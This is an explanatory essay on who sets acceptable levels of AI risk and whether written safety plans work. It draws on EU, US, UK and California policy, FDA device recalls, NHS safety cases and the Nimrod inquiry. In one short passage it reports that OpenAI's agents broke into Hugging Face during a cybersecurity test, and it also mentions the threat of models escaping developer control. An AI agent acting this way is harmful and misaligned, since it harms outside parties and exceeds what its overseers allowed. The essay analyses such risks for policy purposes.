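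After release, the code is much stricter about harm to individuals. If a provider has good reason to suspect that its model led, directly or indirectly, to a single death, it must report the death within 10 days. It must report serious harm to one person's mental or physical health within 15 days. A suicide after a conversation with a general-purpose model could therefore require a report to the AI Office, even if the provider never assessed that risk before release.

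### Who should set the level?

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could stop a model without any law on acceptable risk. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require licensing. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

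Early access is useful because government specialists may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that no company does, and 30 days is enough to find some dangerous flaws. But in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A developer can't design a model to meet a limit it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials judged a model by its danger or by the company's standing in Washington.

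Britain has close to the opposite problem, with a respected testing body and no power to act on its findings. *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's rules on AI safety. The first is "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". Others include no power to halt a release and no independent checks on companies' safety claims. The AI Security Institute tests models only because developers cooperate, and nothing guarantees action when its assessment differs from a company's.

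The committee concludes that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The main argument for this is that a catastrophe would kill many people who never bought or used the product, so the company can't claim their consent. An elected government at least has to answer to them. It is less certain that the government could keep a definition of acceptable risk up to date, and the committee itself says regulation will have to become more flexible. Most leading developers are in the United States and China, so a British limit might only determine what British customers can buy.

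#### Amodei's proposals and the leaked bill

Amodei has asked for government control several times in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he proposed compulsory tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, which would go beyond the president's order. A government agency would be able to block or withdraw a model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) said that companies had to slow down so that safety work could catch up.

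In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause because he considers it infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first.

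Between those two essays, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could seek to block a model if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of a disaster on the Californian scale, meaning over 50 people dead or badly hurt or damage above $1 billion. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from the developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Other federal agencies couldn't suspend models, and the bill would override some state rules on disclosure, incidents and outside evaluation.

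The death threshold determines when the government may ask for an emergency stop. Families could still sue over a single death, and any regulator that sets a limit has to choose a number. Some critics therefore went too far when they accused Anthropic of letting technology firms dictate how many deaths are acceptable.

The criticism of the word "imminent" is harder to answer. Suppose evaluators found a 10% chance that criminals would use a model within three years to kill 1,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, but a judge could reasonably decide that the harm was not imminent. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and that Anthropic conceded its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

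Amodei is firmer in his November essay on both points where the draft looked weakest. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with both positions but considers even Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". If Mowshowitz is right, a law modelled on the best current practice would still permit too much risk.

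#### Testing without the power to refuse

Compulsory testing doesn't necessarily let the evaluator block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that one proposal for federal testing before release gave the evaluator no such power. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. The institute also suggested that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers.

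Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for compulsory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Microsoft wants governments to set limits that tighten as AI research becomes more autonomous, and to keep authority over "consequential decisions". It also wants them to prepare for capabilities too dangerous to leave to a private company's decision, with measures that start with extra tests and safeguards and go as far as restricting computing power. Microsoft wants governments to build on existing industry standards and involve companies' experts from the start. That would save years of work but also give companies a large role in defining what counts as safe.

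| Arrangement or proposal | Who sets the acceptable level | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The provider, in advance | The provider; the Commission can step in afterwards |
| State laws | The developer | The developer |
| US practice since June 2026 | The federal government, without published criteria | The Commerce Department, through export controls |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress, through the test of 50 people or $1 billion | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
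| Microsoft | Governments | Governments |
| UK committee | The government, accountable to Parliament | Nobody yet, which the committee calls a gap |

#### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to control. Sacks has some grounds for suspicion. A company with billions in revenue can afford evaluators and lawyers, while a smaller rival may not be able to, and a slower pace helps whoever is ahead. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call to slow down. Market leaders would be expected to agree if the rules suited them, but also if the danger were real.

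Parts of the plan are hard to explain as self-interest. A wait of 60 to 90 days would first delay the company with the strongest model, and keeping liability exposes Anthropic to lawsuits that a self-serving bill would be written to prevent. Regulatory capture is a better argument against particular clauses, such as company-paid evaluators, than against having rules at all. Without rules, companies set the acceptable level of risk themselves, which gives them more influence than capture would.

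A government that took over the decision would still have to name a probability. The Californian definition and Anthropic's draft both state how bad a catastrophe must be, but use words such as "material" and "imminent" for how likely it must be. For industrial sites, Britain's workplace safety regulator proposed a figure in its 2001 policy document: an accident that kills 50 or more people would be intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier model precisely enough to apply such a limit, but a published figure would at least show how much less specific a rating like Anthropic's "low" is than a number the public could debate.

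## Do written plans make AI systems safer?

Nobody has shown directly that writing a risk management plan makes an AI system less likely to hurt people. A direct test would compare injuries between companies required to write plans and similar companies that were not. Older industries lack this evidence too. Petrochemical plants have to submit safety cases to regulators, yet Sujan and colleagues (2016) cite studies pointing to a lack of evidence that safety cases work as an oversight tool. *Safety Cases*, a later paper, still raises the question of which research methods could produce such evidence.

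Researchers have studied narrower questions instead, such as whether manufacturers recall tested devices less often than untested ones.

### Recalls and missing clinical tests

Two teams have examined AI medical devices that the FDA authorised. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of manufacturer, the year and the medical specialty.

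Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar gap before adjusting for other differences. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study (17 of 218) and 2.6% of those with one (13 of 505). Most of this gap disappeared after adjustment. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost entirely. Product type mattered much more, as manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of software sold alone.

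Even the stronger result from Lee and colleagues doesn't prove that testing prevents recalls. A careless company might both skip the clinical study and write bad software, and a study alone wouldn't fix the product. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a company that never checks its product won't find the faults that would lead to a recall. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in that study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The difference could also arise because these companies sell more units and monitor them more closely.

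Neither team compared devices that had a risk management plan with devices that had none, so their results support requiring tests more than requiring documents. Ren and colleagues' data do favour careful planning in one respect, because the most common problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, concerned how people used them. An accuracy test on stored scans wouldn't reveal that a tired radiologist misreads the display, but a plan that carefully addresses foreseeable misuse might.

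### Safety documents that don't exist

Written safety plans are often missing even where they are required. NHS organisations in England must hold two safety cases for each digital tool, one from the manufacturer and one of their own. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) used freedom of information requests to ask 239 organisations about these documents. The 204 that replied reported 14,747 tools in use, a total that counts a product once for each organisation using it. Among the tools with usable data, 17.3% had both documents and about 70% had neither.

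Some of the missing documents may exist, since several organisations admitted they kept no central record. But the explanations in the replies aren't reassuring. One organisation had started its clinical safety process only in 2022, although the legal duty dates from 2012. Another reviewed old systems only when somebody upgraded them or a serious incident occurred, which defeats the purpose of assessing risk in advance.

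Oskrochi and colleagues didn't measure harm, so it is unknown whether the undocumented tools hurt more patients. They argue that a lack of known harm offers little reassurance, citing faults in England's breast screening IT that affected 122,000 women and took nine years to come to light. This example shows that a software fault can stay hidden for years, but not that a safety case would have exposed it.

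The existing documents may not be much use either. The study didn't assess their quality, but it describes safety cases that organisations had copied from elsewhere or barely adapted from a template. The clinicians who approve them typically get 9 to 12 hours of training. Thirteen organisations did have both documents for every tool, including one with 50 tools, so full compliance is possible for an organisation of moderate size.

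### Promises by frontier developers

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, but these often commit them to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

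The low totals partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But it is harder to excuse every company scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because outsiders can't tell when a company has exceeded a limit it never stated. It is also harder to excuse the zero that seven of the 12 companies scored on internal audit.

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company might do more or less than it publishes. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report those results.

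#### California's first year

California turned promises like these into legal duties in January 2026, so its experience should eventually show whether the law makes a difference. The fullest account so far is *Trust but Verify*, a November report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. It describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims.

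The Carnegie team calls the law a critical first step but says California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. These are expert judgements and don't measure whether models became safer. Some contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

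The worry about incident reports is well founded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. California said the break-in didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

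In November, California sued OpenAI. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on the claim. OpenAI had a published framework when the break-in happened, so having a framework isn't enough to prevent such an incident. But we can't tell from one failure whether there would have been more without the framework.

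### The Nimrod and "paper safety"

The main criticism of written plans is that organisations use them to justify decisions they have already made. The standard example is the loss of a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, on 2 September 2006. Leaking fuel caught fire on a hot pipe during a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before.

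The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The Nimrod safety case had taken almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

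BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and gave its customer the misleading impression that the work was complete. The fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among the unfinished entries, and the ministry's team later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for hazards, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. An AI company can make the same mistake if it has announced a launch date, or if millions of people already use its product without obvious trouble.

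In a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave argued that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they gave people a false sense of security. If he is right, a bad plan can be worse than none. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's base might have challenged the aircraft's safety case, but they had no part in writing it and very few knew it existed.

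Haddon-Cave also found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the Nimrod. Critics of written plans often leave this out, though it makes the Nimrod an argument for good plans too. He still considers safety cases invaluable. He recommended calling them "risk cases", so that writers would stop assuming the equipment was safe, and wanted them to be short, written in-house, and shaped by the people who operate the equipment.

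The Nimrod accident can't show how often plans become mere paperwork, because nobody holds an inquiry when a safety case leads an engineer to move a hot pipe and the aircraft lands normally.

### Can anything stop a plan becoming paperwork?

Defenders of written plans usually propose independent review, publication, criteria fixed in advance, and penalties. The evidence for each is uneven, and much of it comes from outside AI.

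#### Independent review

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so appointing one is not enough to ensure safety. Reviewers also tend to check documents instead of equipment. Haddon-Cave quotes a witness at the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, who complained that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what was happening in practice.

The best evidence that independent auditing can work comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A chatbot's risks are harder to measure than factory smoke, but the result suggests that it matters who pays the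 reviewer. This is an argument against the company-paid evaluators in Anthropic's draft federal bill.

California hasn't made review compulsory. One state law creates a voluntary scheme for approved auditors and another will require auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

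#### Publication

Publishing a plan lets outsiders catch a broken promise, as they did with Grok 4, but it works less well when companies change the promise. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' frameworks. About three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, and did not mention 30% even vaguely. They did not clearly identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

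These figures need some caution because a Claude model did the first round of coding, Zhu settled the doubtful cases, and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu also counts a commitment as weakened if it became looser in one way and stricter in another, which raises the total. Even by the lenient figure, a reader who relied on the companies' summaries would miss almost a third of the changes.

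Requiring companies to list every commitment they change would be a simple way to make revisions easier to follow. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its main policy, and the one Zhu checked in full showed all five material changes. California requires companies to justify a material change within 30 days, but not to list each commitment they have altered. A compulsory list might also make models safer, but there is no evidence of this yet.

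#### Criteria fixed in advance

Medicine offers the best evidence for setting criteria before seeing the results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers registered their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other changes, such as better ordinary care, may explain part of the drop. But one would expect such a drop if researchers had previously been choosing the outcome that looked best.

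No comparable study exists for AI, though one case shows why early criteria matter. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. The final framework, which xAI published in August, no longer included the thresholds. The timing doesn't prove why xAI dropped them, and the company may have had a good reason. But outsiders could notice the change only because xAI had published the draft.

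#### Penalties

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company earning $500 million, the minimum at which this duty applies, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what counts as a violation, which is a serious problem when frameworks are full of phrases such as "may consider".

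The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, points out that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so the state has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. At a hypothetical detection rate of 1 in 10, a $1 million fine would cost a company an average of $100,000 per violation. The NHS figures show what can happen when nobody monitors compliance with a legal duty. There is no good evidence yet that the fines have changed any developer's behaviour.

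### What plans cost, and what delay costs

Much of the cost of planning is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. If a plan and its tests cost £200,000, a company with 100,000 users would spend £2 per user, while a company with 1,000 users would spend £200. The smaller company might drop its product or sell it to a larger one, and patients would have fewer products to choose from.

Measurements of the real cost are scarce. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth around €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Providers won't learn the true cost until the duties begin to apply. Critics argue that California's rules could burden developers and inhibit innovation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. However, the duty to publish a framework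 doesn't fall directly on small companies.

The £400,000 Nimrod safety case showed that high spending doesn't guarantee protection. Haddon-Cave's advice to keep documents short and proportionate to the risk would probably save small firms money and make the documents more useful. This argument is based on experience, and nobody has tested it on AI companies.

The more serious objection is that delay also harms health, because patients go without useful systems while companies write plans and run trials. This must sometimes be true. The invented X-ray software missed 39 of 1,000 tumours. A delay in which hospitals see another 1,000 tumours would cause 41 extra misses if radiologists working alone miss 80, but would prevent 19 if they miss only 20.

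Testing the software is the only way to know which case applies, and such tests are rare. One paper gives the figures in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that only half of the devices had a reported clinical study at approval, and that 2% of those studies involved randomised trials. For most of these products, the claim that delay causes deaths is therefore a guess about a benefit that nobody has measured.

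Early release has a drawback that is easier to measure. Lee and colleagues found that 43% of recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. They suggest either requiring trials before release or granting clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The second option would get a useful product to patients sooner, but the first patients would still be exposed to any problems a trial later found.
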